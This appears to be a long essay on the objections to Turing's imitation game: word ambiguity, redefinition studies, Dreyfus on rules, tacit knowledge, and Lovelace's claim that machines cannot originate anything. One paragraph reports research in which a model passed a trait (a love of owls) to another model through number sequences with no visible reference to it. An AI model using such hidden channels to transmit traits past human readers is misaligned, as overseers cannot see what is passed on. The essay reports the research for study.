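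Machines have had more trouble with double meanings. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) introduces the subject with the headline "Drunk Gets 9 Years in Violin Case", which is funny only to a reader who sees both meanings of "case". In 2023 Alisa Liu and colleagues asked language models to explain the different meanings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted 32 per cent of GPT-4's explanations, compared with 90 per cent of those in the researchers' own dataset.

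In 2025, Alessandro Zangari and colleagues tested language models on altered puns. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on". When the researchers replaced the last word with an ordinary one, models often still called the sentence a pun and sometimes invented a double meaning to justify it. The models had evidently learned what puns usually look like and relied on that instead of checking whether the sentence had two readings. An interrogator could use the same test in Turing's game, though people who expect a joke also sometimes find one that isn't there. The models tested are now more than a generation old, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones.

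### New meanings by agreement

Speakers can also give a word a new meaning by announcing it, as the removal men do with their piano. For some years, language models seemed to get worse at handling such changes as they grew. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One of the eleven winning tasks redefined familiar symbols, for instance by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. In a sample, people always agreed with the intended answers, but larger models were more inclined to answer 3. McKenzie and colleagues suggested that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and so pay less attention to the prompt.

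The trend didn't hold generally. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that still larger models recovered on six of the eleven tasks, and that one worked example in the prompt stopped the decline on all of them. But in *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025), Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues gave new values to physical constants and units of measure, and found that larger models again did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers.

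Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, have since tested recent models on the 1,244 items from the contest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Terra, an earlier OpenAI model, did so on 95.0 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, on 63.0 per cent. Without the redefinition, the two OpenAI models used the usual meaning about 98 per cent of the time. Larger size therefore did not prevent models from following an announced change of meaning, and the best models now do it almost perfectly.

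People adjust their agreements in light of later remarks. If somebody asks you to put the kettle on and then wonders aloud whether there is any orange juice left, you may leave the kettle alone. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested whether later remarks also affect how reliably a model uses a new meaning. They used all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words and a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-14B. For example, a prompt might tell the model to treat "letter" as meaning "mouse", then ask it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. Averaged over all the pairs, the instruction raises the probability of the substitute word ("letter" here) from zero to 59 per cent and lowers that of the normal word from 18 per cent to 2.

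The researchers then inserted one more sentence before the question. The model kept the new meaning if this sentence used "letter" where one would expect "mouse", but went back to "mouse" if it used "mouse" in the ordinary way. A sentence that swapped the words in the opposite direction also reversed the instruction. Without the instruction, the sentence with the odd use of "letter" had hardly any effect.

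The experiment measured which word the model would use itself, so this last result can't show whether the model understood the odd sentence, as Davidson's listeners do. The model didn't pick up a new meaning from one strange use, but a listener who understands Mrs Malaprop's "epitaphs" doesn't start saying it too.

People also give words special meanings without saying so. Wu and Xiao describe a contract in which "Trademarks" means only the names in an attached list. A later clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, but nothing in that clause shows that a similar name missing from the list doesn't count. In a controlled test, they invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and asked models multiple-choice questions without supplying the definitions. GPT-6 Astra got 4.2 per cent of the questions wrong when the word had its usual meaning,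 12.7 per cent when the word was made up, and 36.5 per cent when it was a common word with a private meaning. An unfamiliar word at least shows that a definition is missing. When the model was given a short explanation of the terms, its overall error rate fell from 18.2 per cent to 1.8 per cent.

Repeating the question didn't help much. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 such questions wrong, and on 93 of these it gave the same wrong answer every time when asked ten more times. Its stated confidence barely helped to identify the wrong answers. These figures are rough because a model wrote the questions and their answers. One of the researchers checked 27 of them and found 14 faulty or unsupported, though he had deliberately included many doubtful ones.

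Wu and Xiao didn't test people on the questions. Someone on their first day at the trading desk would presumably make many of the same mistakes, but unlike the models in this experiment, they could ask a colleague what a word meant.

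## Conduct and speech that no list of rules covers

The removal men with their "hippo" make up a rule of language as they go, and critics of Turing have seen the same thing in human conduct generally. However many rules someone writes down for driving or for comforting a friend, a case will turn up that the rules fit badly, and sensible people will bend them. Language and conduct are open-ended in the sense that no set of rules fixed in advance covers every case, because people stretch or change the rules in using them.

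Unboundedness is a different property. The two rules about Ann and Bob produce an endless number of sentences, but they also determine in advance whether any given string of words follows from them. A driver at a junction can only stop or go, but there is no end to the circumstances that could make either choice a mistake.

| | Unbounded | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | no | no |
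| Sentences about Ann and Bob | yes | no |
| Stopping or going at a junction | no | yes |
| Conversation | yes | yes |

Unboundedness is no obstacle to a machine, but open-endedness looks like one, because the table that describes a discrete-state machine seems to be a set of rules fixed in advance.

### Red and green together

Turing addressed this objection in 1950 under the heading "The Argument from Informality of Behaviour". A driver might have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping may be safest, though it could cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could provide rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for those arising from traffic lights.

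Nobody can write a list of rules that gives a sensible answer every time. A list can cover every case if its last line is "otherwise, stop", but a driver who always obeys that line will sooner or later block an ambulance.

As Turing reconstructed it, the argument runs:

1. If each person had a definite set of rules of conduct by which to regulate life, people would be no better than machines.
2. There are no such rules.
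3. So people cannot be machines.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The same reasoning would show that cats don't have four legs, because dogs have four legs and cats are not dogs. Turing called the mistake an undistributed middle, though logic textbooks now usually call it denying the antecedent. He doubted that anyone ever put the argument quite so baldly, but he believed that people relied on it.

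Turing suspected that people who made this argument were confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept, such as "Stop if you see red lights", that people can be conscious of and act on. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", and it holds whether or not anyone knows it. Turing accepted that such laws govern every machine and that anything they govern is some sort of machine, so the argument becomes valid if we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. But it is then no longer obvious that people lack a complete set. People clearly have no complete set of rules of conduct, but only scientific observation could reveal complete laws of behaviour, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough to rule them out.

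### A programme that defied prediction

As an example, Turing described a small programme he had written for the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies, even in a thousand years, to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. Observers would have failed to find the law governing the replies, even though it was simple.

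*Turing's Wager?* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2023) traces the example to a discussion in Manchester on 27 October 1949. Polanyi had said that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet, and that an investigator who couldn't work out the programme in Turing's simple machine would have no better reason to call the machine unspecifiable.

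Nobody knows how the programme worked. Turing had broken German ciphers during the war, and Copeland and Proudfoot suggest that he may have simulated a cipher machine such as the one the British called Tunny. Tunny turned each letter into five binary figures and added to them five figures generated by its wheels, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If the letter was 01101 and the wheels produced 00100, the machine printed 01001. In a ten-wheel version, two wheels contribute to each figure and all ten move one step after every letter. Because the wheels have different numbers of positions, from 23 to 59, they return to their starting point together only after about 7 × 10^15 letters. The wheel patterns take up 403 of the roughly 40,000 bits Turing had.

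But a plain copy of that machine would not have justified his boast. An observer who typed 00000 would see exactly the figures the wheels produced. Each figure comes from only two wheels, so someone who guessed their lengths could predict every later reply after seeing 84 of them. If Turing did start from Tunny, he must have either added something or trusted that nobody would guess the design.

*The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) credits Turing with using the example to argue that a full mathematical description of the brain would take well over a thousand years, since the brain is more complicated than his programme. Copeland and Proudfoot find no such argument in his writings. It would also be a bad argument, because a cipher is designed to hide how it works, and something more complicated that wasn't designed to do so could be easier to understand.

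Turing's reply defeats the argument it addresses but proves little else. It gives no evidence that complete laws of human behaviour exist, and even if they do, Turing still needed his separate claim that a computer can approximate a machine that isn't discrete-state. His example of a programme that observers can't work out from its replies is also slightly awkward for anyone who hopes to imitate people by watching them, since a brain might be at least as hard to work out, though the imitation game doesn't require exact prediction.

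The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Plastic Machines*, thinks Turing was too quick to attribute machines' lack of diverse behaviour to small storage. More storage lets a machine hold more rules, but doesn't by itself keep its behaviour relevant as the situation changes. Later critics made this problem of relevance their main argument.

### Rules for applying rules

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) imagined teaching a pupil to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When we protest, the pupil insists that this is going on in the same way. We could describe the pupil as following a different rule, to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and so on. Every example we gave before 1000 fits that rule too. If we write out a further rule to explain what we meant, the pupil can misread that as well. Wittgenstein concluded that a rule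 does not determine how it should be applied, and that training and a shared practice settle what counts as going on correctly.

Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, reports that Wittgenstein drafted part of this discussion, his remarks about a machine that seems to contain its future movements, in response to Turing, after the two talked in the summer of 1937. Wittgenstein observes that when we reason about an ideal machine, we speak as if all its movements were already inside it, and forget that a real one can bend or break. Many philosophers have taken these remarks as an attack on the idea that the mind works like a machine. Floyd instead argues that Wittgenstein credited Turing with explaining formal logic through something ordinary, a person calculating step by step, and warned others against misusing the idea. He later wrote of Turing's machines, "These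 are humans who calculate."

The point about rules does not show that a machine must go wrong after 1000. A pocket calculator goes on to 1002 without interpreting anything, because its circuits cause the next step. Whether 1002 is correct depends on what people accept, but the imitation game also relies on people to judge a machine's replies. A follower of Wittgenstein may still say that the calculator only acts in accordance with a rule and does not follow it. That is a claim about how to describe the calculator, which would print the same figures either way.

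The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) turned the difficulty into an argument against artificial intelligence. His central text is Dreyfus (1992), *What Computers Still Can’t Do*, an enlarged edition of a book from 1972. The regress can be set out in five steps:

1. To apply a rule, one must recognise that the present situation is of the kind the rule covers.
2. If a further rule does the recognising, something must apply that rule as well.
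3. The series of rules cannot go on for ever.
4. So people must in the end cope with situations by some means other than rules.
5. A computer has only rules, so it cannot cope as people do.

*Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), a set of lecture notes on Dreyfus's work, uses chairs to illustrate the difficulty of defining a concept by rules. A beanbag chair has no legs or back, and people sit on bicycle saddles but don't call them chairs. Even what counts as part of a chair depends on whether you want to buy it, paint it or ship it. If programmers added rules for how context changes the concept, those rules would depend on context too.

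Dreyfus thought that bodily and social skill stops the regress. His 1998 article *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language* returns to Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. Dreyfus pointed out that knowing the sizes of boxes and pens doesn't settle what the sentence means, because somebody in a James Bond film might whisper it and mean a tiny box inside a writing pen. The context determines which facts matter. Programmers in the 1970s tried to supply contexts one at a time, with a script for restaurants and a frame for birthday parties, but found that the computer had no way to tell which context it was in. Dreyfus held that our everyday background consists of know-how, not hidden beliefs, so writing it out as beliefs is "a task one cannot even begin".

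The fourth step of the argument is convincing, but the fifth is not, because a computer also reaches a point where it stops consulting rules. In the machine Turing described, an instruction ending in 17 makes the executive unit add. The wiring produces this result, so the unit doesn't have to look up what 17 means. The regress therefore ends in mechanism for the computer, as it ends in skill for the person. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books, made the related point that a programme can be fully determinate at every step without guaranteeing a solution, because it only produces strategies that are likely to help.

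Dreyfus could answer that adding two numbers is not the same as sensing what matters in a room full of people. He would be right, but his argument would then depend on whether people can build something sensitive to context out of steps like addition, and no longer on the regress. In 1998 he allowed that conversation with computers was "not in principle impossible", but he doubted that the techniques of the time would achieve it.

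Dreyfus was arguing against programmes made of explicit rules and facts, and techniques have since changed. He described such programmes as what Turing had proposed, which is half right. Turing considered building a complete system of logical inference into his child machine, so that "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true" would set it to work. He also considered making the machine as simple as possible and leaving nearly everything to teaching, and he noted that learned processes never give a completely certain result, since otherwise nobody could unlearn them.

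Language models are much closer to this second plan. A model runs the same fixed arithmetic for every word, so it has laws of behaviour in the strictest sense. But no rule such as "stop at red lights" is written anywhere in GPT-3's 175 billion numbers. Asked what to do when red and green lights show together, a model gives an answer that depends on all its numbers and the rest of the conversation, and it will change its advice if the user mentions an ambulance. This fits Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour. Nobody can write out complete rules of conduct, but a machine that runs on fixed laws can still handle cases that no written rule mentions.

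### Twenty-five million facts

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the largest experiment in writing common sense down. His staff typed in facts that every adult knows but encyclopedias leave out, such as that dead people stay dead, and a logic program would then draw conclusions from them. After 40 years Cyc had about 25 million entries.

The computer scientist Peter Denning and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse wrote in *Can Machines Be in Language?*, a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, that even this collection "could not add up to a background of common sense" or turn rule-based programs into experts. Dreyfus deserves credit for predicting something close to this when most of the field disagreed with him. Seymour Papert of MIT, for example, subtitled his 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, "A Budget of Fallacies".

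Denning went further in his 2026 book, *Turing's Mistake*. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he thinks Cyc confirmed that much of what makes people experts cannot be put into propositions. That would explain Cyc's disappointing results, but Cyc may instead have needed a billion entries, or the program may have been too slow at finding the relevant ones, a problem Bar-Hillel had worried about. Cyc also tested only one way of giving a machine common sense, which was to have people state it.

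### Knowledge that nobody states

Denning and Rousse argue that learning from text must fail for a similar reason. They use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't put into words, and quote Polanyi's remark that "We know more than we can tell." Their case against language models runs like this:

1. Speech rests on a background of customs, assumptions and skills that speakers share without noticing.
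2. People cannot write down what they don't notice that they know.
3. A language model infers only from what people have written.
4. So a language model is unlikely to acquire the background.

The weak point is between the second step and the fourth. People may leave traces of what they know in what they write, even if they never state it. English speakers say "a lovely little old clock" and not "an old little lovely clock", though few could give the rule for ordering the adjectives. This knowledge is tacit, but a program that predicts the next word can learn it from the millions of sentences that display it. Manners work in much the same way. Novels seldom explain how long to wait before changing the subject after bad news, but they show characters waiting.

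Text should then be a good source for some kinds of tacit knowledge and a poor one for others, especially bodily skill. Qihui Xu and colleagues reported this pattern in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, after comparing how people and language models rated 4,442 words on many scales. The models' ratings came close to people's on abstract and emotional qualities. They were further off on the senses, such as how strongly a word suggests a smell, and furthest off on movement, such as how much it involves the hands or feet. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on the visual scales. The result supports Denning's view that the body matters, and suggests that other kinds of training data can supply part of what text leaves out.

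Models did less well on common sense about other people's opinions. Tuan Dung Nguyen, Duncan Watts and Mark Whiting noted in 2025 that tests of common sense usually assume everyone shares it, although people often disagree about what is obvious. They asked people and models whether they agreed with various everyday claims and whether they thought others would. Most models scored below the median person at matching and predicting the majority view. Smaller open models did surprisingly well against the big commercial ones, so size alone did not solve the problem.

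Running even a small shop takes practical know-how. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of stock, prices and customers at a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes below cost, and it gave employees a discount when nearly all its customers were employees. After about a month it had lost money. Manuals for shopkeepers don't warn against offering a staff discount when all the customers are staff, because no shopkeeper needs the warning.

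That December, Anthropic reported that the shop had mostly stopped losing money with newer models and better tools. It still nearly agreed to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, which few human shopkeepers would have known. The failures changed with each new model, which would be unexpected if a barrier in principle caused them.

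Denning's firmest claim is that we don't know how to encode skilled performance for a machine. He gives the example of a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to play beautifully. But the violinist can show the pupil, and roboticists use the same method to train robots without putting the skill into words. They steer a robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and joint positions, then train a network to continue such recordings. The company Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that robots trained partly in this way could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though they made some mistakes. Denning adds that a robot cannot grasp how the musician feels. That may well be true, but it is a separate question from whether a robot can perform the skill.

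The sociologist Harry Collins (2008), disagreeing with Dreyfus in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, claimed that a machine would need only a minimal body to pass a well-designed Turing test, but that it would have to be somehow embedded in social life. Training a machine on what billions of people wrote to each other embeds it only to a limited degree, and whether that is enough depends on how demanding the test is.

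Denning also predicts that networks will build up a tacit knowledge of their own, so that "we cannot read theirs". Alex Cloud and colleagues found something like this in 2025. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write out sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60 per cent of its answers, up from about 12 per cent, although human readers could find no reference to owls in the numbers. This counts against Denning and Rousse's argument, since written data passed on a trait that it never stated. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same network, which suggests that Dreyfus was right about the importance of a shared background.

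### Arguing about the words

The philosopher Alva Noë thinks that critics and engineers alike oversimplify speech. In *Rage against the machine*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Aeon, he accuses Turing of two sleights of hand, one of which was to replace speech with typing. A Turing machine needs inputs and outputs that someone can specify by their physical form alone. Typed characters meet this condition, but Noë holds that speech does not, because it is a bodily activity that people improvise together and has more in common with dancing than with text messages.

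Turing was open about substituting typing for speech. He chose typing so that voices would not give the players away, and his conjecture concerns typed conversation. The premise about speech is also doubtful. A digital telephone line measures the sound wave 8,000 times a second and sends each measurement as eight binary digits, and two people can quarrel, flirt or console each other over it. The digits don't specify what the speech means, but the definition of a Turing machine doesn't require them to.

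The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things face a "large world" full of ill-defined problems, while an algorithm exists in a small one where everything is already well defined. But precise symbols can state a vague problem. "My sister isn't speaking to me and the wedding is on Saturday" is an exact string of characters, but what to do about it is ill-defined, and an advice columnist has to answer from the text alone.

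Noë also objects that Turing took games, with their settled rules and clear winners, as the model for human exchange. He compares talking to playing the piano, where the player makes music by struggling against the instrument's constraints. Speakers constantly ask what somebody meant, object to a word or demand a better one, and these disputes are part of talking and change the language. In his view, machines have no concerns of their own, and so they "invent no new language."

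The evidence on how language models repair everyday misunderstandings favoured Noë. Omar Shaikh and colleagues reported in 2025 that the models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification in conversation, and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. This fits Wu and Xiao's 2026 finding that models assumed a word had its usual meaning when it had a private one. Companies train chatbots to answer at once, so their failure to ask may be a habit rather than an inability, but an interrogator could still exploit it.

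The claim that machines invent no language is harder to judge. A video that spread in February 2025 showed two voice assistants recognising each other as machines and switching from English to beeps, but two engineers had programmed the switch. Better evidence came that year from Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, who ran a naming game with groups of two dozen or more copies of a language model. In each round, two copies each picked a name from a list and earned points if they picked the same one. Each copy saw only its own recent rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group, yet the group settled on one name. Groups sometimes favoured a particular name even though single copies had shown no preference for it. A small minority of copies that kept using a different name could later get the rest of the group to switch to it.

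Many human conventions arise this way, with nobody in charge and no rule set in advance. But the researchers supplied the list, the points and the reason to agree, so this does not refute Noë's remark that machines "make no new games."

Tom Kouwenhoven, Max Peeperkorn and Tessa Verhoef went beyond choosing from a list in a 2025 experiment, in which language models learned an artificial vocabulary with no pattern and used it to tell each other which object they meant. The vocabulary gradually developed some regular structure, as it does when people play the same game. When the researchers passed it from one generation of models to the next, it became easier to learn, but sometimes only because the same word came to stand for many objects. This can also happen with human players unless they need to make themselves understood, though the models' vocabularies ended up less like human ones.

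### A brain too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith give open-endedness a mathematical form. In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keep the core argument of the first, which Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out step by step. Shortened, it runs:

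1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer intelligence equal to ours is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No such model of a complex system is possible.
4. So no machine will equal human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith describe a complex system as one in which averaging over space and time loses information, and whose behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. Conversation is their main example. People can converse because they share knowledge, language limits what a speaker could mean, and each speaker interprets remarks in light of the intentions of the moment. Since these intentions keep changing, Landgrebe and Smith say that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". They expect a machine to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question,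 or to miss a pun.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches, first objects that the third step conflates two claims, that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems and that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction, and rely instead on the failure of known methods and the opinion of eminent physicists. One of their own sources on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

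The second step is weaker still. Rapaport, arguing against Landgrebe and Smith, thinks a machine need only simulate human intelligence, not emulate it by copying the inner process in detail. An engineer can build a steam engine without an exact model of the turbulence inside it. People also misread emergencies and miss puns, so a machine that sometimes did so could still fall within the human range. Rapaport argues that a partial model may even be necessary, since an agent that took account of everything would never act.

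He did agree with them that statistical learning alone would not be enough, and in 2023 he expected progress to come from combining it with hand-written common sense. Machines have since improved a great deal with very little hand-written common sense. The point about steps applies only to crude models of text. A programme that predicts each word from the previous two would lose track of a conversation, but a language model's next word can depend on anything in its context window.

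The worry about distributions has more substance. Past text is an imperfect guide to the next conversation, which may take a new turn. Philippe Laban and colleagues tested a mild version of this in 2025. They gave fifteen language models ordinary tasks, such as writing code, but had a simulated user reveal the requirements a bit at a time. The models scored 39 per cent lower on average than when they received the full instructions at the start. They tended to guess at the missing parts, commit to an early answer and then build on the mistake. When the researchers put the same fragments into a single message, most of the loss disappeared. The models could therefore use the information, but they handled it badly when it arrived over several messages, as it usually does in conversation.

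## Whether a machine can originate anything

A machine could keep up with a conversation that takes new turns and still, on Lovelace's view, contribute nothing of its own. Critics have quoted her remark against computers since the 1940s, usually in a stronger form than she wrote it.

### What Lovelace wrote

In 1843 Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a computer Babbage never completed, and added notes much longer than the article. In the last note she warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing," she wrote. She said it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and could follow mathematical analysis but not anticipate new truths.

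Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Later writers turned this into the claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Turing pointed out in a footnote that her statement does not contain the word "only". He was right, but this does little to weaken her objection, because she also wrote that the engine has no pretensions to originate anything, which already rules out most of what "only" would.

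Lovelace was less dismissive elsewhere in the notes. She suggested that the engine might compose music of any complexity if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could work on. Hartree quoted her remark about originating in 1949, but did not think it settled whether later machines could think for themselves. Turing agreed, and added that Lovelace had merely had no evidence that they could.

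People who quote the remark may mean any of four claims:

- A machine does only what people tell it to do.
- A machine never does anything new.
- A machine never surprises us.
- A machine deserves no credit for what it does.

### Orders and initiative

Turing's quickest reply to Lovelace relied on the Analytical Engine's universality. With enough storage and speed, the Engine could have mimicked any discrete-state machine, so if any such machine can originate something, the Engine could have too. This argument doesn't establish whether any machine can originate anything.

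Turing's plan for a machine that learns gave him a better reply. Someone who programs a calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step, but the teacher of a learning machine has no such picture, so Turing found it strange to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He also remarked that most of the programmes we could put into a computer would make it do something senseless. He suggested that intelligence is a slight departure from the "completely disciplined behaviour" of a calculation, but not one that leads to random behaviour or pointless loops.

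Turing's 1948 report distinguishes discipline from initiative. A universal machine shows discipline in its most extreme form, since it does exactly what its instructions require. Turing thought that intelligence also needs initiative, which he illustrated with a story. A schoolmaster asks the young mathematician Gauss to add 15, 18, 21 and so on up to 54. Gauss at once writes down 483, presumably because he has noticed that the fourteen numbers are evenly spaced and so average 34.5. A foolish master might tell him that he should have added them one by one.

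Language models do many things that nobody knew how to order them to do, in Lovelace's sense. Engineers know how to order the training, but nobody could have written out the steps by which GPT-4 interprets a metaphor from a Serbian poem. The computer still carries out every multiplication exactly as ordered, but this is a law of behaviour in Turing's sense, and human nerve cells may obey such laws too.

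The claim about orders still has some force if it is about goals. Turing thought that problems needing initiative often require finding a number with a given property, and that a machine could do this by searching. Such a search shows initiative in reaching a goal, but someone else may have chosen the goal, as the schoolmaster did for Gauss.

### Surprises and consequences

Turing said that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", mostly because he calculated hurriedly. He might assume that the voltage at two points was the same, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act when the source is a man or a book.

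Turing replied that machines often surprised him. This answers the literal claim that a machine can never surprise us, but it proves little about originality, since events that involve none, such as a burst pipe, can also surprise people. His next point is stronger. He thought that people deny machines can surprise us because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet players have spent centuries finding out what follows from them. Theorems also follow from axioms, so if this kept a machine's results from being new, Euclid's theorems would not have been new either.

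By 2026, machines were surprising people who had thought hard about what to expect. In November, a mathematician and a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Ideas that set off more ideas

Turing also considered a version of the objection in which a person injects an idea into a machine, which responds briefly and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile, in which the disturbance from a neutron dies away unless the pile is above a critical size. Turing thought most human minds are sub-critical, because an idea given to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were super-critical, so that a single idea may lead them to a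 whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical too.

Arithmetic shows why size might matter so much. Suppose each idea leads on average to k further ideas, each of which does the same. If k is less than 1, one idea leads on average to 1/(1 − k) ideas, counting itself, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If k is 1.1, the average number of new ideas grows by 10% each round and reaches about 117 in the fiftieth. A modest improvement when k is near 1 can therefore completely change what a machine does, so experience with small machines is a poor guide to large ones.

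Turing's comparison of minds to atomic piles is based on how many ideas a mind produces in response to each one it receives, not on whether those ideas are any good. A programme that printed ten random sentences in response to each sentence it read would be super-critical by this measure. To build a theory, a mind also has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

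Turing replied to the claim that machines do nothing new by suggesting that there may be nothing new under the sun. Nobody can be certain, he wrote, that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or result from following well-known general principles. This raises the same doubt about people as about machines, but it does not answer a critic who thinks that some human work is new in a way that no machine's work could be. Answering that critic requires an account of what newness is.

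In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden gave the most widely used definition of creativity. She called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. It may be new only to the person who has it, as when a pupil rediscovers a theorem, or new in history. She distinguished three ways of reaching such ideas.

| Kind | What the thinker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining | joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | describing the heart as a pump |
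| Exploring | searches within an accepted style or set of rules | finding a new chess opening |
| Transforming | changes a rule that defined the style, so that new ideas become possible | doing geometry without Euclid's postulate about parallel lines |

Combining and exploring suit machines, since a programme can join ideas at random or search a space with known rules. Critics who think that machines can't originate anything usually mean that they can't transform the rules. A programme can change its own rules, but it needs other rules to decide how. Geraint Wiggins, who studies computational creativity, argued in 2006 that transforming is a kind of exploring, in which the thinker searches through possible sets of rules. If he is right, a machine that can search for ideas could also search for new rules. This is difficult in practice because there are very many possible sets of rules and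 most are useless.

### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci thought that Turing's game rewarded trickery, and in 2001 they proposed a test based on Lovelace's remark. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output does not come from a chance fault in the hardware, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
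3. The machine's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci built a program, Brutus, that wrote short stories about betrayal. Brutus fails the Lovelace test because they could explain every sentence by pointing to what they had put into the program.

The third condition is the weak point because it makes originality depend on what the designer fails to understand. The same machine, unchanged, could pass at first and fail after its designer had studied it further. The word "explain" is also ambiguous. The designers of a language model can explain any sentence as the result of a very long series of multiplications, so if that counts, no computer can ever pass. If an explanation has to give reasons that a person can follow, many large models already pass, and so does a badly written programme that its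 author no longer understands.

Turing had noticed the attitude behind the test, remarking that if you describe the method by which a machine could do something impressive, people will think the method "rather base". By that standard, a full account of the brain would show that Shakespeare originated nothing. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complained about a related habit among critics, who say that of course AI can now do the latest thing, deny ever having doubted it, and name something it has not yet done as the real test.

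In 2014 the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed a version of the Lovelace Test that does not depend on whether the machine's designers can explain its output. A human judge picks a kind of work and sets conditions for it, such as a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the judge is satisfied with the result and a referee agrees that an average person could have met the conditions. This test measures how well a machine meets a demand, not originality in Lovelace's sense, because the judge supplies the unusual combination.

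### Post and the creativity of mathematics

Logic seems to offer a proof that machines cannot be original. In 1944 Emil Post concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative". His reason was that, for some well-defined parts of mathematics, no fixed mechanical system can list all the truths.

We can number all possible programs and run each one with its own number as input. Some eventually stop and others run forever. Suppose a machine, called a prover, prints only the numbers of programs that never stop on their own number. We can then write a program that takes a number n, runs the prover, and stops if the prover ever prints n. This program also has a number, which we can call e.

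When program e receives the number e, it stops if and only if the prover prints e. If that happened, the prover would be wrong. Since the prover makes no mistakes, it never prints e, so program e never stops on its own number. We can add this missed truth to the prover's list, but the improved prover misses another one, and so on.

Post took this to mean that mathematicians must always be ready to go beyond any system they have written down. But doing so takes no inspiration in this case, because a simple program can calculate e from the prover's text. A machine can therefore extend its list repeatedly too. If it follows a fixed plan, the whole process is itself a prover and cannot prove some further truth.

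The proof does not depend on what the prover is made of. If some program could generate everything that mathematicians would ever prove, and they never made a mistake, the proof would apply to them too. To escape it, people would have to be free from error, and it would also have to be true that no program could generate everything they would prove, which is what critics of machines were trying to show. Mathematicians can adopt a new axiom because it seems right, though they may be mistaken, and a machine could do the same.

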